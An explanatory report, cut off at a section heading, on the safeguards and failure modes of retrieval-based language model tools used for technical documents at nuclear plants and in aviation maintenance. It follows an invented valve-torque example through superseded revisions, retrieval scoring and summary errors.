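# Safeguards for Retrieval-Based Language Models in Safety-Critical Technical Work

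## What these systems do and how an error can lead to a wrong action

Language models are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. Nuclear utilities and other operators of hazardous equipment have begun to use them for the fairly narrow job of finding and summarising technical documents. Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds passages in a document collection and a language model writes an answer from them. The engineers, operators and mechanics who read the answers may act on them within minutes, on equipment where a mistake can injure people or disable a safety system. Organisations therefore add safeguards, including source citations, automatic checks, restrictions on what the system may search or answer, and review by qualified staff. How much protection each safeguard gives depends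 on where in the system an error arises.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a mechanic at a nuclear plant has finished work on a valve and needs to know the torque (turning force) for tightening the bolts on its cover. Revision 7 of the plant's procedure lists 85 newton metres. Revision 8 lists 70, because the plant has switched to a new gasket (the seal under the cover) that 85 would crush. The procedure is a controlled document, which means staff must use the current approved revision, here revision 8, instead of earlier ones. The mechanic types, "What is the bolt torque for this valve?" Later sections return to this invented example.

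The system can search only its corpus, the collection of documents that the plant has opened to it. Plants have to keep old records, and these are a large part of what staff want to find. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*, Erin Bowe, an innovation supervisor at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, described the tool that staff there wanted, which would return the entire history of a part when an engineer typed "find valve X". A corpus that serves this purpose will contain both revisions.

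Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages, usually of a few hundred words, and computes an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so a computer can find similar texts by comparing their embeddings. When someone asks a question, the retriever computes an embedding for it and ranks the passages by how well they match. Many systems also use keyword matching, which handles part numbers and abbreviations better. In the valve case, the two torque passages are almost word for word the same, so they get almost the same score, and minor differences in wording determine which ranks first.

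The generator, a language model, then receives the question and the top few passages and writes an answer, normally with links to its sources. If both revisions are among those passages, the answer may give either figure. If only revision 7 is there, the answer will probably be 85 newton metres, with a citation to revision 7. That answer is supported, meaning that it follows from the passage cited as its source, but it is wrong for the valve on the bench.

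Working systems have more steps than this. *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (Mercier, de Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility. The software first classifies the user's question and rewrites it in the vocabulary of the indexed documents, for instance by spelling out acronyms. It then retrieves passages by keyword and by embedding, reorders them, and fits as many as it can into the model's limited input. The model writes an answer with sources, and a final rule-based step turns screen codes and document references into links. The median response took 8.3 seconds, most of it spent writing the answer.

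When the passages exceed the available space, the packing step drops the lowest-ranked ones first. In the valve example, revision 8 could be in the corpus and match the question well, but still never reach the generator because revision 7 and a few training handouts ranked above it.

### Ranking, summarising and drafting

Staff can use these systems in three ways, each with different risks. When the system only ranks documents, a mechanic opens one from the list. The mechanic then works from text that an engineer wrote and the plant approved at some point, with a revision number. The typical error is that the needed document is missing from the list or ranked too low.

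A worker who reads a summary instead of the document is reading new text that nobody has approved and that perhaps only one person will ever read. The summary can contain a mistake found in no document in the corpus, such as combining the torque from one revision with the gasket from another. It can also leave out a condition. For example, "70 newton metres" is incomplete advice for a mechanic who has fitted the old gasket.

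When a model is used for drafting, its text becomes a document, such as a procedure or a licence filing, so an error lasts longer. If a draft of revision 9 wrongly gives 85 newton metres and the reviewers miss it, every later mechanic will find the wrong figure in the controlled document, and every later search will return it as current. However, a draft goes through a formal approval that a summary on a screen does not. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory who uses AI to draft regulatory and safety documents, estimated in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that it gets him "between 70 and 90%" of the way, and stressed that the expert remains responsible. This is one user's impression, and it does not show whether the remaining 10 to 30% is easy to spot.

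An organisation that starts with the first use may later adopt others. Jordan Tyman, the director who oversees the AI project at Diablo Canyon, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that the next question was how to apply the search tool to developing procedures, training and assessments.

### Neutron at Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) says its Diablo Canyon plant was the first US nuclear plant to install a generative AI tool on site. The company had planned to wind the plant down by 2025, but California reversed that decision in 2022. PG&E then had to prepare a licence renewal application of about 3,000 pages when its workforce had already begun to leave. The plant has more than 9,000 procedures, and its records are spread across six systems. In The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used at a Nuclear Power Plant* (April 2025), PG&E vice president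 Maureen Zawalick estimated that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching them, roughly the working time of seven or eight full-time employees.

The tool, Neutron, comes from Atomic Canyon, a local start-up. The company trained its own retrieval models, called FERMI, on public records of the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). PG&E announced the installation in November 2024 and, according to World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024), promised significant cost savings and better efficiency.

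When PG&E introduced Neutron in the spring of 2025, the first users could search only public regulatory records. The company planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports, with generated summaries, in the third quarter, and it seems to have kept to that plan. Business Insider's *California's last nuclear power plant has turned to AI to solve its big paperwork problem* (2026) reports that a phased rollout with training sessions began in July 2025 and that all 1,300 workers had access by the autumn. It lists operating and maintenance procedures and past design changes among the documents that staff retrieve. In KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026), a PG&E representative dated the start of regular use to August 2025. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon (2026) still named the plant as a current user, and Axios' *The nuclear industry has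 a new AI tool* referred to ongoing work there. By then, Diablo Canyon had well over a year of experience with the tool, including about a year of regular use, and staff could ask it questions like the mechanic's about the valve.

The benefits that PG&E reports are its own estimates. Zawalick told Business Insider that a team of 12 would typically have needed about 180 days to collect the documents for an investigation into a safety valve, and that a team of the same size could do it in 40 days with Neutron. Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes what is probably the same case, but gives 181 working days as the length of the whole investigation, not just the document collection. It gives 40 days as what a team could achieve, and there is no sign that PG&E timed one. The figures also fit badly with the estimate of 15,000 hours a year for the entire plant, since twelve people working full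 time for 180 days would spend over 17,000 hours on a single valve. Some saving is plausible, but its size is uncertain, and none of these numbers measures whether the summaries were correct.

### NIVA and the Ontario assistant

The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) applies Atomic Canyon's technology to documents that the whole industry shares. Austin (2026) describes each organization's role in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, a presentation to an NRC symposium. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, sponsors the project, and the research institute EPRI manages it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, and Constellation Energy, the largest US nuclear operator, also contribute. Atomic Canyon won the development work in a competitive solicitation.

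In August 2026, after a six-month pilot, Atomic Canyon announced that NIVA was available to commercial plants that belong to the three industry organisations. Its Knowledge Assistant uses regulatory guides, industry guidance and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. Its Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past plant events by meaning and keyword, and lets the user ask follow-up questions about the results. A third part, for troubleshooting, is still in development. Austin describes its purpose as AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions, which is much closer to advice about what to do to a machine.

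Atomic Canyon, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), says that NIVA searches the industry's collective knowledge and Neutron searches a station's own licensing basis, procedures and maintenance history. The mechanic would ask Neutron the torque question, and would ask NIVA whether other plants had seen leaks with the same gasket.

Atomic Canyon reports that NIVA's users have started to see benefits, but it gives no figures, and its announcement contains no error rate. Austin's title slide has a note that all the screenshots show "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT". Adoption has still been quick. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI* ("US nuclear reactors begin to adopt AI"), a Chinese summary of an October 2026 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that nearly all of the 94 US reactors were offered the chance to bring AI into their operations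 during the year and that most accepted. NIVA accounts for part of this. Nuclearn, a competitor whose product also searches plant records, claims more than 65 US partners. The acceptances could include both plants where a few engineers have logins and plants where mechanics consult the tool every shift.

Ontario Power Generation has published more measurements than either American project, though its tests were very small. Its assistant answers questions about the software the utility uses to manage engineering work, purchasing and inventory. Users choose one of three modes, for questions about the vendor's manuals, the tables and fields of the underlying database, or how to use screens and internal procedures. Mercier and colleagues compared the assistant with manual search on 30 test questions and had nine employees do timed tasks.

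| Measure | Manual search | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per task | 14.2 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| Share of top five results that were relevant | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Share of responses whose source grounding reviewers accepted | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Tasks completed without handing over to an expert | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| User confidence (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.9 | 4.0 |

All the differences favour the assistant. Mercier and colleagues ran exploratory significance tests on five of their measures, and none reached the conventional threshold of 0.05; the lowest p-value, for the relevance of the top five results, was 0.096. They did not test the difference in task time, and they describe the study as a pilot. The third row is the most relevant to safety, because reviewers still did not accept the source grounding of one response in five, while users' confidence rose by more than a point.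 Most of the tasks also carried less risk than looking up a torque value, since a worker who opens the wrong screen usually notices. The team lists procedures that no longer matched current practice among the remaining causes of failure, the same problem as in the revision 7 example.

### The fall-back argument

Trey Lauderdale, the founder of Atomic Canyon, has argued that AI document search is not risky. He told The Markup that if the tool fails to find what a worker needs, the person can "just fall back to the previous way they would search", which means checking databases one at a time and sometimes pulling paper files. The tool does not alter documents or operate equipment, so on this view the worst outcome is some lost time. The argument has some merit. Manual search also has limits. In the Ontario pilot, people who searched by hand completed fewer tasks without an expert's help than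 people who used the assistant.

But the argument assumes that the worker knows the tool has failed. The worker can tell when a search returns nothing or lists documents about the wrong pump, but not when a summary is wrong and plausible. A mechanic who reads "85 newton metres" sees the right unit, the right procedure number and a figure that was correct until the last revision, so nothing prompts the mechanic to search the old way, even though that is still possible. A ranked list can also fail without warning if it includes revision 7 but not revision 8. However, someone who opens revision 7 has a revision number to check, while someone who reads only the summary may not.

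Workers save time with the tool because they skip the old search. Repeating that search every time as a check would eliminate the savings, but if they return to it only when something looks wrong, it protects them only in those cases. Workers may also become less able to fall back on the old search. Diablo Canyon's databases require significant institutional knowledge to navigate, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the plant was losing experienced people before the tool arrived.

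Lauderdale made his case when Neutron's users could search only public regulatory records, and it fits that stage better than the next. If a summary misleads a licensing engineer about an old NRC filing, the engineer and several colleagues will often have weeks to discover the mistake, whereas a mechanic using a torque wrench has only minutes.

A better defence of the tool is that staff read the documents anyway. The Markup points out that a wrong summary does not change the underlying document. Richard McWhorter, a consultant to the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, saw PG&E demonstrate Neutron in December 2025. KCBX reports that he told the committee the plant's approach keeps people as the decision makers and has them validate what the tool returns. He saw no significant safety concern, but still advised the committee to review the plant's use of AI frequently. Unlike the fall-back,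 this defence does not depend on anyone noticing a failure, because the worker is meant to open the source every time. It does depend on the worker actually doing so on a busy shift, after the tool has been right many times, and a demonstration is poor evidence of whether that happens.

### From a wrong summary to a wrong action

Several things have to go wrong in sequence before the mechanic damages the gasket, and a different safeguard acts at each point.

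| Step | In the valve example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus contains a document that should not guide the work | Staff can search revision 7 alongside revision 8 | Restricted scope: limits on which documents the system may search for which purpose |
| The retriever favours the wrong passage | Revision 7 ranks first, or revision 8 drops out for lack of space | Better retrieval, including filters on revision status |
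| The generator writes a wrong or incomplete statement | "85 newton metres", or "70" with no mention of the gasket | Exact quotation in place of paraphrase; limits on the kinds of question the system may answer |
| The answer reaches the screen | The mechanic sees a figure with no warning | Automatic checks, and abstention: declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient or unreliable |
| The mechanic accepts the answer | Nobody opens the current procedure | Source citations that lead the reader to the document |
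| The mechanic acts on it | The wrench goes to 85 | Expert review and independent verification: a second qualified person checks from the source, without relying on the first person's result |

These safeguards can all miss the same error. Suppose the answer is "85 newton metres" with a citation to revision 7, which is no longer in force. An automatic check that compares the answer with the cited passage will pass it, because the passage contains that figure. The mechanic who opens the link and compares the numbers will also accept it, unless he or she checks whether revision 7 is still current. A colleague who types the same question into the same tool will probably get 85 as well, so independent verification has to start from the current procedure.

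## Finding the right passage in controlled documents

The mechanic can get a wrong answer if the search fails to give the generator revision 8. Whether the search finds that revision depends on how the plant prepared its documents, how the software scores passages, and how many searches it runs before it answers.

Ontario Power Generation has published a detailed account of these steps, although it concerns electricity prices rather than maintenance. The company files rate cases with the Ontario Energy Board, which are applications about the prices it may charge. Its staff have to search thousands of pages of exhibits, testimony, financial schedules and engineering studies. *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (De Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes the search system, which is separate from the company's asset-management assistant. As with the documents mechanics use, similar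 versions exist for different years, and a passage from the wrong year can look like a good answer.

### Preparing the documents

Many old plant records are scanned images, which text recognition software must convert to text before anyone can search them. If the software misreads a smudged "70" as "76", the generator will report 76, and an automatic check against the stored text will pass it. Only a person who opens the scanned page will see the true figure. De Costa and colleagues treat the quality of text recognition, along with the handling of tables and page layout, as the upper limit on the quality of the indexed text.

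Tables and drawings cause more trouble. A torque value in a table means little without its row and column headings, and software that flattens the table into running text can separate the value from them. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a common light aircraft. One table in that manual gives 450 to 500 inch-pounds for half-inch tubing, but only in the column for steel tubing. To keep such layouts intact, the system searches pictures of the pages instead of extracting their text. Its retriever, ColQwen2, divides each page into small patches, computes an embedding for every patch, and compares each word of a question with all the patches on a page. This requires a much larger index and more computing. Ontario Power Generation sends charts and figures to a separate image-reading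 model that is weaker than its main one, because the main supplier could not process images in Canada and the company is not allowed to send the data abroad.

Next, software splits the text into passages. Ontario Power Generation uses passages of 500 to 800 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 375 to 600 words. Shorter passages match narrow questions better because each embedding covers fewer topics, but they hold less context and can separate an instruction from its conditions. In the valve procedure, the torque might appear at the end of one passage and the note "for the new gasket only" at the start of the next. To reduce this risk, some systems repeat the end of each passage at the start of the next, and others split the text at its headings.

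Ha and colleagues found the same problem with whole pages. They asked which caution applies when a technician installs the GIA 63, an avionics unit, in its rack. The installation section starts on page 333 of the file, two figures follow, and the caution appears on page 336. The retriever returned page 333 but missed page 336 because it handles each page separately and had no information linking the two. A technician who relied on that result would have read the installation instructions without the caution.

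Each passage needs labels. Ontario Power Generation records the exhibit and the rate-case year. A plant would need at least the procedure number, revision, approval status, reactor unit and equipment tag. These details usually appear on a cover sheet or in page headers, so most passages lose them when the software splits the document, unless it copies them onto each passage.

### How a missing label brings back the old torque

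One of the two torque passages reads "Tighten the cover bolts to 85 newton metres in a star pattern", and the other is identical except for the number. Without revision labels, nothing in the text shows which one is in force. The plant can filter passages by revision status, but the filter's exact rule determines what happens when a label is missing or out of date.

| Labels in the index | Filter that leaves out superseded passages | Filter that admits only current passages |
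|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 70 | 70 |
| Revision 7 has no status | 70 or 85 | 70 |
| Revision 8 has no status | 70 | No passage found |
| Revision 7 still marked current, alongside revision 8 | 70 or 85 | 70 or 85 |
| Revision 7 still marked current, revision 8 not yet loaded | 85 | 85 |

The filter that admits only passages labelled current is safer, because the looser filter lets an unlabelled revision 7 through. When a label is missing, the stricter filter returns either 70 or nothing. If it returns nothing and the generator declines to answer, the mechanic will notice.

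Neither filter helps when a label is out of date, which happens easily. The text of revision 7 does not change when revision 8 replaces it, so software that looks only for new or edited files will index revision 8 and leave revision 7 labeled as current. The plant could avoid this by having the search tool check each document's status in the document-control system during each search, but it would have to connect the two systems and maintain the connection.

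Even when the status is correct, the search may also have to use the unit label. If the plant fits the new gasket to Unit 1 in the spring and to Unit 2 in the autumn, then for half a year the new torque is right for Unit 1 while the old one is still right for Unit 2.

### Keywords, embeddings and their combination

Once the passages are ready, the retriever has to score them. A standard formula for keyword search is BM25, which Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, use to find reference material for exam questions. For every word that the question and the passage share, BM25 adds:

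IDF × (k₁ + 1) × f ÷ (f + K)

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and k₁ is a constant, usually about 1.5. K equals k₁ for a passage of average length and is larger for longer ones. IDF measures how rare the word is. If n of the N passages in the corpus contain it, IDF equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5)). Suppose a plant has 100,000 passages, of which 5,000 contain "torque" and 20 contain the valve's tag, CV114. IDF is about 3.0 for "torque" and 8.5 for the tag, so a match on the tag counts nearly three times as much. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, so in a passage of average length, ten occurrences score only 2.2 times as much as one.

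The mechanic typed "this valve" and gave no tag, so keyword search has only common words to match. Keyword search also fails when the documents use another name for the same thing. Ha and colleagues mention that one aircraft manufacturer may write "washer" where another writes "spacer". Embeddings can match such terms because they do not depend on shared words.

Search methods vary a lot in how well they find the right passage in engineering text. *STELLA* (Kim, 2026) compared BM25 with seven embedding models on NASA technical reports. Kim selected 500 passages and had a language model write two questions about each. One question used the passage's technical terms, such as "propellant", and the other replaced them with descriptions, such as "a chemical that burns to propel a rocket". The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the right passage moves up the first ten results.

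BM25, a keyword search method, scored 0.77 on questions that used the exact terms and 0.55 on questions that used descriptions instead. The best embedding model, Llama-Embed-Nemotron, scored 0.84 and 0.74, but another, BGE-M3, scored below BM25 on both (0.76 and 0.49). On procedure questions that used the exact terms, only one of the seven embedding models beat BM25, by 0.002.

Kim concludes that practical systems need to combine both methods. This is plausible, but the experiment only tested each method separately. STELLA also leaves out tables and figures, and its rules prohibit questions that ask for a single number, so the mechanic's question could not appear in it.

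Ontario Power Generation does combine the two. Its score for a passage is:

S = α·S_semantic + (1 − α)·S_keyword

S_semantic measures how similar the embeddings are, S_keyword measures how well the words match, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. Another model then reorders the best results by processing the question and each passage together.

No choice of α solves the revision problem. Suppose revision 7 scores 0.82 for meaning and 0.60 for keywords, and revision 8 scores 0.81 and 0.60. With α at 0.5, revision 7 ranks first with a total of 0.710 to revision 8's 0.705. It ranks first for every α above zero, and at zero the two tie. Ontario Power Generation handles a similar problem by excluding passages from outside the permitted exhibit and rate-case year before ranking, however well they match. De Costa and colleagues warn that a search without this rule can mix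 evidence from different cases in a way that makes no legal sense.

Part numbers and negation cause a similar problem. "Do not tighten the bolts while the line is hot" shares nearly all its words with an instruction to tighten them while it is hot, and the tags CV114 and CV141 differ only in the order of two digits. A retriever that ranks by topic similarity will probably place each pair close together. Ha and colleagues saw a mild form of this in the GIA 63 search, where three of the five pages were about other equipment and only mentioned the unit. STELLA does not test such pairs. A plant could write its own test from past revisions, using questions whose old and new answers differ by one number or by the word "not".

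### How often the right page turns up

The usual measure of a retriever is recall@k, the fraction of all relevant passages in the corpus that appear in the first k results. If three passages are relevant to a question and two of them are in the top five, recall@5 is two thirds. Testers average this over many questions.

Ha and colleagues measured how well systems find the right passage using 400 questions about a Cessna manual. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions and answers from the manual, and two maintenance researchers and two certified technicians reviewed them.

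| Type of question | Recall@1 | Recall@3 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 73.5% | 91.5% | 95.0% |
| Diagram | 47.3% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| Caution or safety note | 77.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Specification | 77.5% | 95.0% | 100% |
| All | 69.0% | 88.1% | 93.4% |

Searches for specifications, the type closest to the torque question, did best. Searches for diagrams did much worse than the rest because a drawing contains few words to match. In one failed search, the right page was a drawing titled "Forward Avionics Equipment Installation", which did not name the unit in the question. The procedure pages referred to the drawing only as "Figure 201", a number that recurs in every chapter.

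These results probably overstate how well the system would work in practice. Questions that a model writes from a page tend to repeat the page's wording. One test question asked for the figure that shows "the 0.25-inch notch location at the door low point", which a technician who had not seen the page would be unlikely to type. The corpus also contained only one edition of the manual, so the retriever had no superseded pages to return by mistake. Ha and colleagues note that every revision of the manual would require new embeddings, but they did not test retrieval from a corpus that contains both old and new pages.

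They then gave the top five pages to another model, GPT-4.1, and had it answer 100 of the questions. Retrieval took about 12 seconds and the answer another five on a basic processor, for less than one cent per question. The answers were on average 87.2% similar to the reference answers, but this measures similarity of wording, not correctness. The answer about half-inch tubing gave the exact torque range but scored 86.6%, below the average. An answer with one wrong digit would probably have scored about the same.

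A retrieval error can lead to a wrong instruction. In one example, the question was how to remove a VHF antenna. The retriever missed page 337, which has the procedure, but returned page 338, which has a drawing of the antenna. GPT-4.1 composed a plausible five-step procedure from the drawing, but left out the manual's first step, setting the master switch to off.

Many jobs need more than one passage. The mechanic needs the torque, the note about the gasket and perhaps a warning about pressure in the line. If the retriever finds each of the three with probability 0.9, independently, it finds all of them with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. In practice the misses may not be independent. The probability is 90% if they always happen together, for instance because the whole document is missing from the corpus, and 70% if they never coincide.

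Retrieval is harder still for larger jobs. Ha and colleagues cite an earlier report in which work on one connector in the Airbus A320's anti-skid system required 62 sections of the maintenance manual and 11 other documents. If a retriever had a 99% chance of finding each section, again independently, it would find all 62 only 54% of the time.

### From a single search to agents that plan

Ontario Power Generation's first design ran one search per question and sent the best passages, 15,000 to 25,000 tokens in all, to the generator. The cost was predictable, and faults were easy to reproduce because the same question always returned the same passages. But the system could not search again if the first search missed, which could happen when a passage boundary fell in the wrong place, when the question and the document used different words, or when the answer depended on facts in several documents.

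The only remedy was to send more passages, with diminishing returns. De Costa and colleagues define the efficiency of the input as η = R/B, where R is the number of relevant tokens and B is the total. If 1,000 of 20,000 tokens are relevant, η is 5%. Doubling the input might add only 200 relevant tokens, which would lower η to 3%. Cost and response time grow with B, and the answer can get worse because the model may miss a fact among the irrelevant text. In the valve example, a larger input is more likely to include revision 8, but it will probably also include revision 7 and several training handouts.

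The company therefore let the language model run the searches itself, as an agent, a program that chooses its own next steps. The agent sends a query, examines about five passages, and then rewords the query or narrows it to one exhibit or year. When the passages point to a particular document, a cheaper model can read all of it and report back. The agent should take this step only if the expected gain in evidence, ΔU, outweighs the extra time ΔT and cost ΔC:

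ΔU > λ_T·ΔT + λ_C·ΔC

The two λ weights express how much the company wants to avoid delay and expense. De Costa and colleagues do not explain how the agent estimates ΔU before anyone has read the document, so in practice the rule depends on the model's judgement.

An agent that found revision 7 of the valve procedure could then look for later revisions, which a single search cannot do, but nothing guarantees that it will. Token use is also harder to predict, because each call to the search tool adds tokens and a run of poor queries can use more than a single search would. During a long task, intermediate results also accumulate in the model's input and crowd out relevant information.

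To deal with the overhead and the crowding, the company added planning. The main agent now breaks a question into parts and gives some of them to subordinate agents. One of these might extract every capital expenditure for 2022 to 2024 from a single exhibit and return only a summary, which keeps the main agent's input short. The agents also write small programs to search and calculate, so they no longer need a separate call for every operation. The resulting system is more complex to maintain, needs a secure environment for running the programs, and takes longer to answer hard questions. For maintenance work, another drawback would be that every summary passed between agents can lose a condition, such as the gasket in the valve example. De Costa and colleagues acknowledge some loss of detail when the main agent condenses its own earlier work.

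There is little evidence that planning works better. De Costa and colleagues describe the single search from experience and leave a comparison of all three designs on the same questions to future work. They report logs from 14 runs of the planning system, six of them on Energy Board questions. They count all six as successful but don't define success. In the Energy Board logs, the agents made 67 passage searches and read seven whole documents. The sampled runs took between 25 and 223 seconds, with a median of 92, although the paper also says that complex research typically takes 10 to 20 minutes. A rate-case analyst can wait that long, but a mechanic with an open valve may give up and rely on memory.

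Planning also shifts risk to the step where the agent infers the permitted exhibit and year from the question's wording. If it infers the wrong year, the rule that excludes other years will exclude the right passages. When the agents run out of options without finding enough evidence, the published procedure has them write an answer marked as uncertain instead of declining to answer.

### Questions that no single passage answers

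Some questions concern a whole collection of records, such as which failures recur in winter across a fleet. Ai, Karr and colleagues (2025), in *KEO*, tried to answer such questions with a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things. One link might run from "fuel tank sumps frozen" to "engine quit", weighted by the number of records that contain it. The system finds the entries closest to the question, follows their links, keeps the links with the highest weights and turns them into text for the generator.

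Ai and colleagues used incident records of one to three sentences each from the US Federal Aviation Administration. GPT-4o wrote 83 questions about patterns in the records, and another maintenance dataset supplied 50 questions about how to respond to a given fault. Two large language models graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the average grades GPT-4o gave two of the three generators, using a graph built from 100 records.

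| Questions and generator | No documents | Passages | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, Gemma 3 | 3.70 | 4.12 | 4.31 |
| Patterns, Phi-4 | 3.68 | 3.90 | 4.09 |
| What to do, Gemma 3 | 3.75 | 3.84 | 3.86 |
| What to do, Phi-4 | 4.01 | 4.17 | 3.96 |

The graph somewhat improved answers to questions about patterns and made little or no difference to questions about what to do. Most of the score differences are smaller than the spread of the individual grades, and no maintenance expert graded the answers. The questions about what to do are also a weak test of retrieval, because the dataset with the correct actions was not in the searchable records. The system could find only similar cases, and a model with no documents did nearly as well. The results therefore provide little evidence about a plant where the right procedure is in the corpus. In the mechanic's case, a graph would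 also have the revision problem, because it would store 85 and 70 as two torques for the same valve unless every link had a revision label.

### Training a retriever on the field's own documents

Domain tuning changes the model instead of the search around it. *INDUS* (Bhattacharjee, Trivedi et al., 2024) describes how IBM and NASA did this for scientific documents. They first trained a model to fill in hidden words in about 66 billion tokens of text, mostly scientific papers, so that it learned the vocabulary. They then trained it on pairs of related texts, such as a paper's title and abstract or a question and its answer, which moved the embeddings of each pair closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. A nuclear plant could pair past questions with the procedures that answered them, and the model might learn that "MOV" and "motor-operated valve" mean the same thing.

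On 398 test questions from NASA's fields, the INDUS retriever reached a recall@10 of 0.71, compared with 0.67 for BGE, a general retriever of the same size. A third model, which had the same training on pairs as INDUS but had learned its vocabulary from general text, reached 0.66. The scientific text therefore added four or five points, or 16 to 20 questions. A smaller version of INDUS scored 0.73, so differences of a few points may be partly chance. On a general benchmark, BGE beat the larger INDUS model by 0.52 to 0.41.

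Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested a complete search system on 26 questions from experts. It ranked the right document first for 69% of the questions with INDUS and 54% with RoBERTa, an older general model. That is a difference of only four questions, and the comparison did not include BGE.

Atomic Canyon applied the same idea to nuclear power. It trained FERMI on about 53 million pages of NRC records, using Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. The announcements of Neutron and NIVA include no recall figure for FERMI, so they do not show how much this training improved on a general retriever. The NRC records are largely licence applications, inspection reports and correspondence, while the work procedures a mechanic searches are full of local tags and abbreviations. A plant would have to measure recall on its own procedures to know whether FERMI finds them.

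### Whether to tune the model or improve the search

De Costa and colleagues argue that better retrieval is more practical than fine-tuning, or training the model further. They write that large models are expensive to adapt and that a fine-tuned model's knowledge goes out of date as new filings arrive. They did not fine-tune a model for comparison, so their argument rests on experience rather than measurement.

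The argument also concerns the generator, a different part of the system from INDUS and FERMI. The generator would have to absorb the content of the filings, whereas a tuned retriever only learns which texts are similar, and the facts stay in the documents. When revision 8 replaces revision 7, the plant computes embeddings for the new passages and updates the labels, with no new training. A company could accept de Costa and colleagues' argument about generators and still buy a tuned retriever.

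For generators, the best test of the argument uses the licensing exam for US reactor operators. Hwang and colleagues used the exam's general fundamentals section, which covers components, reactor theory and thermodynamics. Their 14 exam papers came from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021 and had 697 scored questions in total. A human candidate needs 80% to pass.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, on 3,577 other questions from the NRC's question banks, with explanations written by a stronger model. They also gave the model up to four retrieved passages from US Department of Energy handbooks. They split the handbooks either at the headings or into 1,000-character passages that overlapped by 200 characters. In one variant, they included retrieved passages in the training data as well.

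| Passages supplied in the exam | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on questions | Fine-tuned on questions with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 75.6% | Not tested |
| Fixed length | 62.3% | 79.8% | 77.5% |
| Split at headings | 64.6% | 77.6% | 75.5% |

Fine-tuning alone added 24 points and retrieval alone added 10 to 13. Together they added less than the sum of the two, presumably because they supply some of the same knowledge. The best combination passed 8 of the 14 exam papers, and no version without fine-tuning passed any. The scores may be slightly too high, since the NRC adapted some exam questions from its question banks and the originals stayed in the training set.

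Hwang and colleagues ran the fine-tuning and the exam on a single workstation, and the finished system needs no network connection, though they used an online model, Gemini 3 Flash, to write the training explanations. The result still weakens the objection about cost, at least for a model of this size, but it does not answer the objection about frozen knowledge. The exam covers physics and engineering that hardly change, and it leaves out plant-specific rules, technical specifications and emergency procedures. Fine-tuning can teach a model how a gasket works, but if it also teaches the model that the torque is 85, the plant has to undo that when revision 8 changes the figure. Until then, the model might repeat the old figure even when given the new passage.

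Splitting documents at headings worked better than splitting them at fixed lengths, but fine-tuning reversed this result, so a plant that changes its generator should test its splitting method again. The model that trained with passages did worse than the one that trained without them. Hwang and colleagues suspect a flaw in their setup, because the explanations drew on different passages from those the model saw. The model may have learned to state facts that its passages did not contain, which retrieval is supposed to prevent.

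Revision labels are a better first investment for a plant than training either the retriever or the generator. Even a perfectly tuned retriever would place the two torque passages next to each other, because they mean almost the same thing, and a perfectly tuned generator would still report 85 if it received only revision 7.

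## How summaries go wrong and how often

Even when the search works, the generator can give the mechanic a bad answer. Suppose it receives the relevant passages of revision 8, which give the torque as 70 newton metres "for the new gasket only" and include a warning to release the pressure in the line before touching the bolts. The generator has to shorten this text without changing the instructions.

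### Six kinds of error

| Error | What the mechanic might read | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | "Retighten the bolts after 24 hours." | No revision contains this step |
| Contradiction of the source | "The torque of 70 newton metres applies to both gaskets." | Revision 8 limits it to the new one |
| Dropped condition or exception | "Tighten the bolts to 70 newton metres." | The limit to the new gasket is missing |
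| Changed number or unit | "Tighten the bolts to 70 foot-pounds." | This is about 95 newton metres, enough to crush the new gasket |
| Two revisions merged | "Fit the new gasket and tighten the bolts to 85 newton metres." | The gasket comes from revision 8 and the torque from revision 7 |
| Omitted warning | The right torque for the right gasket, with no mention of pressure | The mechanic may loosen a bolt on a pressurised line |

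A mechanic who compares the answer with revision 8 can catch a contradiction or a changed number. Invented content is a little harder to catch, because the mechanic has to confirm that a step is not in the document. Merged revisions are harder still if the answer cites both documents, since each half of the sentence matches a real source.

Dropped conditions and omitted warnings are probably the hardest errors to notice. Everything left in the answer is true to the source, so a mechanic who checks it sentence by sentence will find nothing wrong. The mechanic has to read the procedure itself to see what is missing. Citation recall, the share of statements that their sources fully support, is 100% for "Tighten the bolts to 70 newton metres" even if the answer leaves out a condition or warning in the procedure.

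### How often conditions disappear

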